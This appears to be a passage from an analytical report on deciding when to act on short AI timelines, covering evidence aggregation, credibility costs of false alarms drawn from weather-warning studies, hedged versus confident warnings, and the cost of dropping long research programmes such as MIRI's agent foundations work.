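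She had mostly one independent reading. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay before publishing their own forecast. The correct way to combine two readings is to multiply the likelihood ratio of the first by the ratio of the second *given the first*. If the second only restates the first, its ratio is 1 and it changes nothing. At 1.5 to 1 each, four independent readings would raise a 10% probability to 36%, while one reading repeated four times would raise it to 14%.

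Cotra's commentary adds that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' own work far more, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends on computing power. This makes METR's finding more significant if it is right, but no more likely to be right. She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar speedup, about twelvefold. Infobae adds that METR treated those answers, gathered in informal polls, as very weak evidence.

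Readings taken months apart can also share a source. The AI Futures revisions of 2026 relied on METR's time horizons in April and its Anthropic report in November. In August Kokotajlo also used a METR experiment on programmers' productivity as a lower bound. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call that experiment's data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it is, so errors in shared evidence don't always favour short timelines.

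Biases in a measure don't average out over repeated readings. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress on real work, it does so every month, and eleven such readings could push the policy researcher's confidence past 90% without good reason. Evidence from other sources helps more, if it is independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well steady and accelerating curves predict data that weren't used to fit them, and finds strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. But one of those three is METR's time horizon, which may not be independent of the evidence the researcher already has.

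### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice with more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance in sudden leaps, so policymakers may have to weigh a risk with little evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared, and there may be no time left to protect it. The experts describe two partial solutions: safeguards that take effect when specified warning signs appear, and rules that require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it.

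*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation is itself a policy choice that tends to favour the industry. Companies hold much of the evidence, and risks that are new or hard to measure get neglected. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. The paper proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

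A 2025 draft report commissioned by California made a similar argument. It also drew on the tobacco case, in passages quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, and warned that if the most extreme predictions are right, the cost of inaction is extremely high.

One weakness of the tobacco comparison is that people remember the industry's delaying tactics because smoking did cause cancer. An industry will also call for more evidence when a risk is imaginary, so such calls are weak evidence of whether the risk is real. The case for gathering evidence doesn't depend on the comparison, though. A law requiring assessments like METR's, with limits on what the company may redact, would be a fairly small burden if timelines are long and would help governments act sooner if they are short. In signal detection terms, the law would raise d′, the ability to tell real risks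 from false ones, whereas demanding conclusive proof only makes the criterion stricter.

### Will there be a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people waiting for a sign so clear that everybody will act on it will not get one in time. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to learn whether there is an emergency, but those others are trying to look calm too.

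Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. It is weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are drills or burnt toast. He expected that nothing would do the same for advanced AI, because experts would explain away each new advance. Anyone who waits for general agreement will therefore switch late, if at all.

Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that this argument puts too much weight on a single decisive signal. Surveys of experts, open letters and public incidents can each make concern a little more respectable, and people can respond gradually. Groups also have other ways to overcome the fear of looking foolish.

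The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Anthropic's safety policy includes a numerical alarm, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing some of the work. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. That same week, the company had told prospective investors only that it might cross the threshold imminently. If well-informed people can disagree over whether a numerical alarm has gone off, Yudkowsky was right to doubt that a vaguer one would bring agreement. But Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast five days after METR published, without waiting for others to agree, which is closer to what Grace describes.

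People can set their own alarms by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. For example, the title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* names the evidence that would radically shorten its author's timelines. Anthropic's staff later claimed three times that figure, but in polls that METR hardly trusts. A useful alarm is hard to set because it has to specify how to measure a change as well as how large the change must be.

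### When more evidence is worth the wait

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and will arrive in time. For example, in the first half of 2026 Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because the strong results of one new model, Claude Mythos, might have come from an unsustainable jump in training compute. METR later saw Anthropic's compute data and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. Anyone whose decision depended on that question had a good reason to wait.

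McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. Should the director wait for it? Suppose the analysis has a 60% chance of pointing the right way. It would then move her estimate from 20% to either 27% or 14%.

If her threshold is 10%, both possible results are above it, so waiting would cost her time and gain her nothing.

If her threshold is 25%, the analysis could determine whether she switches. If a premature pivot carries a loss of 1 and a late one a loss of 3, her expected loss is 0.60 if she stays put whatever the analysis shows, and 0.56 if she waits and follows it. The gain is small, and it disappears if the delay destroys more than about a ninth of what a prompt switch would save in a short-timeline world. A delay of a few weeks would rarely do that much damage to a research team, but a year easily could.

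Even this small gain depends on Anthropic's analysis telling her something new. It will draw on much of the data METR has already seen, so its likelihood ratio might be only 1.1 to 1. Her probability would then be 22% or 19%, and she would stay either way. An equally thorough outside assessment of OpenAI would be more useful to her, because the two companies' data are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

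## What failed urgency does to credibility

A research director who pivots too early mostly harms her own programme, but a campaign group that does so publicly may also harm everyone who has to warn governments later. A minister who acted on one false alarm may ignore the next. For a public campaign, this loss of credibility could be the largest part of C_early, the cost of pivoting too early.

### Putting a price on lost credibility

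The credibility cost of a false alarm is

**fall in the chance of being heeded × chance that a later warning is needed × value of being heeded**

To heed a warning is to act on it. A minister who listens politely and does nothing has not heeded it.

Suppose a campaign group is considering dropping its slower work to warn the government that transformative AI is about three years away and that legislation is needed now. If timelines turn out to be long, the group loses 10 units in wasted effort. The false alarm also lowers the chance that the government heeds the next warning from 60% to 35%. If there is an 80% chance that the next warning will be needed, and heeding it would then be worth 100 units, the expected loss from reduced credibility is 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 units. This raises C_early from 10 to 30. If C_late is 90, the switching threshold rises from 10% to 25%. A group that puts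 20% on short timelines should therefore wait, although it would have sounded the alarm if it had ignored credibility.

These inputs are invented, and the first is the hardest to estimate. With the others fixed, the group should wait if a false alarm would cut its chance of being heeded by more than about 16 percentage points.

The group also shares its credibility with others. Few ministers distinguish carefully between AI safety organisations, so much of the 20-unit loss falls on people who had no say in the decision. A group that counts only the damage to its own future warnings will set its threshold too low.

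A forecaster can be wrong and keep her credibility if her listeners never notice the mistake or think it was reasonable. She can also lose credibility without being wrong. If she gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, her listeners may remember only the alarm. Mockery is a poor measure of lost credibility because it can come from people who never believed the warnings and so had no trust to lose. Public fatigue is also different from lost credibility, because a minister can be tired of hearing about AI and still believe what she hears, and true warnings cause fatigue as well as false ones.

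### False alarms in the laboratory

In the 1970s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with pain, cancelled the threat, and measured their fear when he made a similar threat. The second threat tended to frighten them less, which he called the false alarm effect. But people can be less afraid and still take precautions, so later researchers measured what people did.

In 2004, Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith worked out what the effect would mean for weather forecasters. They started from the cost-loss model, a form of the threshold rule in which the threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. They then assumed that people comply less as false alarms mount. Under that assumption, a forecaster who gives only yes-or-no warnings should wait for a higher probability than the cost-loss ratio before issuing one. She will miss more storms, but people will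 take her warnings more seriously.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this remedy on students who had to decide, over 60 simulated winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised the students, and the researchers varied the minimum chance of frost at which it recommended salting.

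| Computer advises salt at | Nights it advised salt | False alarms among them | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1 = advice had no influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students who got the most false alarms trusted and followed the computer less than those in the 20% group. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, described the effect as moderate. Roulston and Smith's remedy, raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30%, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions among students who saw only the advice. But at the 20% threshold, stating the chance of frost alongside the advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions.

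Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested when stated probabilities help. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens, worth ten cents. Some saw the probability of a loss and others saw only a recommendation. When the best choice was the one most people would have made anyway, recommendations did slightly better, with 86–87% of choices correct against 78–81% with probabilities. When the best choice was a departure from routine, players who saw the probability made it 88–94% of the time, compared with only 62–68% for those who saw a recommendation.

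False alarms help explain the gap. They made players less willing to follow recommendations to depart from routine, but no less willing to follow recommendations to stick to it, presumably because people who stop trusting a forecast do what they would have done without one. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each false alarm cut the odds of following an unusual recommendation by about 9% when it came without a probability and by about 5% when it came with one. Practice at the game increased those odds. In a second study, explaining how the recommendations were calculated was no substitute for stating the probability.

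### Tornado warnings

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this variation to study tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more.

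Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the paper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms despite those risks.

Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings, so in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents within a month of each event what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If false alarms work by eroding trust, people should notice them, so something else about these counties may explain part of the difference.

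Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States that the local false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict who took protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. But the average respondent lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings were false, and for about 30% of respondents every recent warning had been false. The surveys covered so few counties with low ratios that they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

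Trainor and colleagues review older research on hurricanes and floods, most of which also finds that people respond to the next warning after a false alarm much as before. Carnation, a small town in Washington State where emergency sirens repeatedly went off by mistake, is at the other extreme. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else had come.

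Failing to warn can also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. AI safety groups that stayed quiet before a serious but survivable AI disaster would probably lose credibility too, and that loss belongs in C_late.

### From frequent storms to a single event

Applied directly to AI, the laboratory estimates suggest that a false alarm causes only a small loss of credibility. If one false alarm cuts the odds of being heeded by 9%, the campaign group's chance falls from 60% to about 58%. The credibility loss is then less than 2 units instead of 20, and the threshold rises only from 10% to about 12%. At that rate, it would take many false alarms to lower the group's chance by 25 points.

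One prominent false alarm about AI would probably do more damage than one in a game. Students who salted a road unnecessarily lost a little pretend money, but a minister who fought for an emergency AI law could lose her reputation if the threat didn't appear, and the companies that opposed the law would have good reason to keep reminding people. A single false alarm can also cast doubt on the next message. After a false missile alert in 2018, some people in Hawaii didn't know whether to believe the official correction, according to UCI News. The study behind that report tracked anxiety on Twitter around the alert, so it doesn't show how long the distrust lasted.

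AI alarms also lack a clear end. A tornado warning expires within hours, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. If a warning says AI may become uncontrollable within a few years and that doesn't happen, its supporters can say the danger has only been delayed. That may preserve their credibility with people who already agree, but sceptics may conclude that no evidence would count against the warning.

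The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people who lose trust fall back on what they would have done anyway. For most governments, that means letting AI development continue. A loss of credibility would therefore hurt a call for a pause or a new licensing law much more than a call to keep funding existing research. This matters because people who expect short timelines tend to favour drastic measures.

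### Has anyone cried wolf yet?

People in the AI safety movement worried about losing credibility in 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads were signing public statements about extinction. One of them imagined 2028 in a world where AI that could cause extinction is slow to arrive. AI has brought large benefits and some ordinary harms, humanity has not come close to extinction, and the politicians who took the warnings seriously look foolish. Those politicians are now harder to persuade, just as the period of greatest danger is beginning. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and that it could easily take more than a decade. He also urged them not to antagonise researchers who study AI's present harms, since in five years those researchers might appear to have been right.

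Another member of the movement replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be impressive enough by 2033 that few people would think the alarm had been silly. The first writer agreed that this was a strong objection. But others expected the public to enjoy the benefits, see little of the harm that safety researchers feared, and conclude that the researchers had tried to hold back something wonderful. So far the objection has held up better than the worry, since AI has become much more capable since 2023 and the warnings have not faded from public debate.

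By late 2024, people commonly accused AI safety advocates of raising false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose said they had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. A writer in the movement then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, had said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043.

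She did find some embarrassing examples. One think tank had proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk, although companies had already released models above that level without disaster. She argued that asking for a precaution differs from predicting what will happen without it. That is correct, but it may not protect anyone's credibility, because listeners who hear that a model needs emergency controls will reasonably infer that somebody thinks it is dangerous. Her search was also limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the call and most of her followers shared her views. She conceded that the accusation will be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not arrived within ten years.

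The clearest test of whether failed urgency damages credibility may come when 2027 passes. Ord, in his Forethought essay, expects some people to write off the field then, because so many heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and the media often reported it as a firm prediction. The scenario was meant as an illustration, and 2027 was no longer the team's median date when they published it. Their latest forecast points to 2027, so a quiet year would now damage the team's credibility more than it would have in 2025. Ord warns that by 2035 people working on AI risk may have lost much of their influence in this way. He advises them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if timelines turn out long.

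In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent have already done damage. He says they gave the AI companies free publicity, helped convince the American government that it needed the technology urgently, and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. He adds that the world may end up with a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive.

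Most of these harms happen only if people believe the warnings. If officials rushed to acquire AI because they thought it was about to transform the world, they found the warnings more credible than Marcus would like. That is a serious harm from urgent messages, but it is separate from lost trust, and a campaign that counted only lost trust would overlook it. His last charge is about lost credibility, and he presents it as a possibility. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the movement's forecasts have almost always been wrong, but Mock names no particular forecast in the quoted passage. Marcus himself wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years did not "pass the sniff test", a judgement that nobody can check until 2028 either.

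OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, which gave critics another chance to question warnings about AI. MIT Technology Review covered the response of people who had given those warnings under the headline "The AI doomers feel undeterred". The headline describes their own confidence, which can stay high even as their listeners trust them less.

### The warnings of September 2026

Repeated warnings do not seem to have exhausted the public's trust, because even a junior researcher's resignation drew attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god." when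 Hinton called this figure "not unreasonable".

Prospect describes a "frenzied debate and political scrambling" and finds it odd because the claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking had repeated similar warnings for years. More than a decade of unfulfilled alarm had not stopped people from paying attention, at least in the short run. But people can pay attention to a warning without heeding it, and none of the earlier warnings had given a date that had clearly passed.

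The critics in Prospect mostly raise objections that depend little on whether past forecasts were accurate. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people in the AI industry as the only experts. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would do nothing about the power AI companies already have.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking, at a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, why campaigners against data centres kept apart from those worried about extinction. The audience laughed. He thinks few people outside the movement's own circle take the warnings very seriously, and he attributes this to how the warnings are delivered. Hubinger mentioned human extinction as though it were a curious fact about his colleagues, and the AI Futures Project wrote in its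 forecast of 10 November that if its predictions come true, "we're in a very bad position". Wennerberg argues that someone who truly expected the apocalypse would be out of his mind with fear.

The AI safety movement has a credibility problem, but nobody has shown that failed urgency caused it. Showing this would require asking similar people the same questions over several years, before and after a well-known predicted date passed, about whether they trust AI safety researchers and would support acting on their advice. No such series of polls seems to exist. Polls on how worried people are about AI are a poor substitute, since someone can be very worried about her job and think the talk of extinction absurd. It is reasonable to fear that false alarms about AI will exhaust public trust, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

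### Hedged and confident warnings

A false alarm should reduce trust in a group more when the group was more confident. Suppose a group gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within three years, and a minister thinks it equally likely that this forecast is sound or that the true chance is only 1%. If three years pass without transformative AI, then by Bayes' rule her confidence in the group should fall from 50% to about 45%. If the group had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%.

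Sounding confident may also have benefits. Some campaigners argue that governments rarely act on carefully qualified statements, and that only technical people punish overconfidence. In Bolton and Katok's game, however, stating probabilities made people more willing to take unusual action. But when that action was to pay for protection, the chance of a loss was above 75%, and low probabilities may work differently. In a related road-salting experiment, people who saw that the chance of frost was between 17% and 23% salted less often than people who saw only the forecast temperature, although salting was the right choice. Hubinger's 10% and the campaign group's 20% are in or below that range, so many listeners may hear them as "probably not".

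Giving a recommendation along with the probability seems to help. Players in Bolton and Katok's game who received both took the unusual action 82–91% of the time when it was right, nearly as often as those who saw only the probability. Someone warning about AI can do the same by saying that the event has a one-in-five chance of happening within three years, that nobody knows the date, and that one in five is high enough to justify a law now.

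Suppose that if timelines are short, a confident message would give the campaign group a 35% chance of being heeded in time, and a hedged one 20%. If being heeded is worth 100 units, the expected gain from the confident message is 15 units greater. If timelines are long, the confident message cuts the chance that a later warning succeeds by 25 percentage points, and the hedged one by 10. With an 80% chance that the later warning is needed, the expected loss from the confident message is 12 units greater. The confident message is therefore better only if the probability of short timelines is above about 44%. Even if the hedged message had no chance of being heeded in time, the threshold would be about 26%, still above the 20% probability that the group assigns to short timelines.

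This result depends on listeners remembering the hedge. If journalists drop it, as many did with *AI 2027*, either message may lower a group's credibility by 25 points when timelines turn out long, and hedging would then reduce the group's influence without protecting its credibility. The group can reduce that risk by putting the uncertainty in the headline.

Wennerberg complains partly that warnings get buried in qualifications. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to go about life normally, but he wrote it in a long, heavily qualified post. He could have kept the 20% and made the post shorter and more alarmed. The protest group Stop AI has the opposite problem. Wennerberg finds its members easier to believe because some have been arrested for the cause, but its posters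 read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which leaves no room for the possibility that AI turns out safe. If people later judge the whole movement by that poster, a careful group's hedges will only partly protect it.

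## What is lost when long research projects are dropped

So far, this report has used an invented number for what the director would lose by pivoting too early. Most of that loss is the value of the ten-year programme she would close, which depends on what the programme would still have produced and whether it would have finished in time.

Most of the programme's work has to be done in sequence. Suppose it has five stages of two years each. Extra staff might shorten some of them, but nobody can start the fourth before the third has shown which questions are worth asking. If the programme closes for three years and then reopens, it will finish about three years late.

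The unfinished papers may be the smaller part of the loss. A research team learns things that nobody writes down, such as which approaches failed and why, and this knowledge is lost when the staff leave. Funders who paid for the old programme may not want to pay for the new one. Students who would have joined the team, and later led it, go into other subjects.

These losses are largest when a project grows by attracting people. In his Forethought essay, Ord recalls that in 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Closing either project in its third year would have lost far more than three years of work. But both are successes picked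 in hindsight, and many new organisations and fields never grow this way.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in July 2014, Ord asks which work should be done early and which is better left until the danger is near. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

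Other work loses value if people put it off. The sooner somebody notices that a field is heading in the wrong direction, the more the field gains. Education and political influence are useful for every year that follows. Movement building can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord guessed that one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Poor foresight also does less harm when people build up money, influence and supporters, because they can redirect these when they learn more.

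His last reason for starting early is that deep research may be serial work, but he was less sure of this than of his other reasons. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research on a risk had to begin. The case for continuing the director's programme is therefore stronger if it trains people and builds an institution as well as producing results.

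Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research on a specific risk can show whether the risk is real, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to survive. In each case, the research is valuable mainly for its effect on later work.

Ord assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. That decade ended in 2024. His current median for transformative AI is 2038, which is close to the survey's date but now 12 years away. By his own reasoning, the field should already be moving towards direct work.

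### The discount for late payoff

A long project is worth less if transformative AI might arrive before it pays off:

**Expected value = value if finished in time × (1 − chance that transformative AI arrives first)**

Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, including the time it needs to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its value.

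People with shorter timelines have to discount long projects more. The Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduces gave a 63% chance of arrival by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. If a project due at about that time had a 60% chance of being too late, but would be three times as valuable as the best short project if it finished in time, its expected value would be 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. That is only a little better than the short project's value of 1.

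In general, if p is the chance of being too late, the long project must be at least 1/(1 − p) times as good as the short one to be worth continuing. That is 1.25 times at 20%, 2.5 times at 60% and 5 times at 80%. Suppose the short project is worth 1 on any timeline and the long one is worth 3 if finished in time. Staying with the long project loses 1 if AI arrives first, and switching loses 3 − 1 = 2 if it doesn't. The threshold for switching is therefore 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, so by this method too, a 60% chance of being too late is not enough to justify switching.

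The discount applies only to the time remaining. Suppose the director has finished three of her ten years. Ord's figures suggest a chance of a little under 30% that transformative AI arrives within the next seven, so her programme keeps just over 70% of its value. A new ten-year programme would keep about 60%. The three years she has spent are a reason to continue only because they have brought the results closer. If the work has gone so badly that it still needs ten years, she should discount it like a new programme.

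This simple version slightly overstates the value of long projects in one respect. Ord points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which gives direct work done now an extra advantage, sometimes larger than the discount for lateness. If neglect makes immediate work 1.5 times as valuable, the five-year book has to be nearly 1.9 times as good as the short alternative, rather than 1.25 times. The formula also understates the value of long projects in another respect, because it assigns no value to work that finishes after transformative AI arrives, and some of that work may still be useful.

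Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments. He has no data for this, but the guess is plausible because people's best option is quite often several times as good as their second best.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its main line of work repeatedly and has explained why in its updates. In 2013 it gave up most of its public outreach, including its annual conference, to focus on mathematics. This research became known as agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. One early problem was how an AI system could trust a modified version of itself, given the limits on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Before hiring, MIRI wanted to test the approach cheaply through workshops of four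 to eight people, which cost about $5,000 each (MIRI, 2013).

MIRI judged that part of its theoretical work went well. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* rates the work on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has yet proved) and a related problem 5 out of 5 for both 2015 and 2016. MIRI's work on making AI systems tolerate errors scored 1 in both years.

In 2017 MIRI added a research programme that needed more engineering, to look for new foundations for AI that people could align without relying on the methods behind current machine learning. It planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI also continued its older theoretical research, and its *2017 in review* (2018) lists the theorists Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat among that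 year's new staff. MIRI kept much of the new research secret, partly because publishing it might have helped others build advanced AI sooner.

By 2020 MIRI was spending over $7.4 million a year, and its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he says he can't tell whether the team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others began new experiments. MIRI had published little of the original research, so outsiders could hardly have taken it over.

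In 2023, after two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, aiming to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In June 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money while MIRI handled the administration, but decided against both.

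| Decision | Reason based on timelines | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: mathematics instead of outreach | None given | Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige for outreach, and mathematicians could easily take up a precisely stated problem |
| 2017: new research programme | Advanced AI before 2035 seemed moderately more likely, so slow research was less likely to pay off | MIRI had wanted to run several programmes once it could support a larger team |
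| 2020: scaling that programme back | Progress was too slow for the time that seemed to remain | MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in the approach |
| 2023: policy and communication | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected | The public and policymakers were more receptive than expected, and alignment research had made little progress |
| 2024: parting with the agent foundations team | The leaders doubted that the work would yield significant results in time | Their attention had moved to other priorities |

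If MIRI's leaders had been sure that transformative AI was twenty years away, they would surely have made the same choice in 2013. They would probably still have scaled back in 2020, because they no longer believed in the approach, although with more time they might have put more effort into rescuing it. The 2024 decision depended more on timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the case for calling the 2024 pivot premature will be stronger than for any of the other four.

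In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away, so even in 2024 MIRI wasn't acting on a belief that only a year or two remained. Its leaders apparently thought the theory needed more than nine years, which is a judgement about the problem's difficulty as well as about timelines. Someone who thinks a problem will take thirty years to solve has a reason to drop it even if they expect artificial general intelligence to be twenty years away.

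MIRI's slow progress may not have been good evidence that the research was difficult. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he suspects that this slowed MIRI's work significantly. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If he is right, secrecy motivated by the fear of shortening timelines slowed the research, and the slow progress later became a reason to stop.

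### After the agent foundations team left

Demski's account is also a rare record of how closing a team disrupts a researcher's work. The discussions that led to the decision to close the team took much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and job and grant applications took more. When he wrote, he had been out of work for over a month, had not secured funding, and was asking readers for monthly donations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he mainly intended to do so.

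Supporters set up a network to raise money for several former MIRI researchers, but it received relatively little. Gillen later announced a more stable home in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The group would include himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni, and Scott Garrabrant, who had been on the old team. It plans to continue in the old team's spirit and eventually take on interns and junior researchers. The programme lost time and money but kept several of its most experienced people, so the loss is smaller than the closure suggests, though a less well-known team might not have found a new home.

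MIRI's own funding also became less certain, because it didn't know whether the donors who had supported alignment research would pay for policy work. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, brought in $3.4 million of a $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Two large donations followed, one for $10 million. The shortfall may have had causes other than the switch to policy work, but an organisation with smaller reserves might not have survived until those donations arrived.

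One of the team's supporters drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off at an institution that believed in their work. That seems right, since staying would have left them dependent on leaders who no longer expected them to succeed. It is also a reason not to blame MIRI's pivot for everything the team lost.

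### Programmes that stop for other reasons

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment in four years. It disbanded the team within about a year, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say that time was too short or that the research had failed.

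The discount for late payoff doesn't account for closures like this one. If the director's programme has a 10% chance each year of closing for some unrelated reason, it has only a 48% chance of lasting seven more years. Applying the discount for transformative AI as well leaves about a third of the programme's value. To match an immediate alternative, it would have to be about three times as good, or somewhat less if she can publish useful results along the way. Few researchers include the risk of closure when they compare a long project with a short one, and over seven years it may well be larger than the risk from short timelines.

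A team can also change its goal without breaking up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, turned to more practical goals in late 2025. A change like this preserves much of what the team knows if the new work needs the same skills. Lobbying needs different skills from agent foundations research, so MIRI could not have preserved much of its team's knowledge this way, and some of its staff might have left anyway.

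### Could AI researchers do the work later?

The newest argument for dropping long projects is that AI will soon be able to finish them quickly. Ord made part of this argument in 2014, when he noted that later tools might make the same research easier. Anthropic is now working on automated alignment researchers. If such systems could do seven years of research in a few months, the director would lose little by stopping now and handing them the rest of her programme in 2029.

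How much AI systems could take over depends on the research. MIRI's 2013 strategy separated mathematical problems, which can be stated precisely, from philosophical ones that are so confusing that nobody knows how to state them. AI systems are best suited to precise problems with answers that are easy to check, such as proving a given theorem, running a well-defined experiment or writing code that passes a set of tests. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also covered work of this kind, and it measured how fast models were becoming more capable, not how fast research was making them safe.

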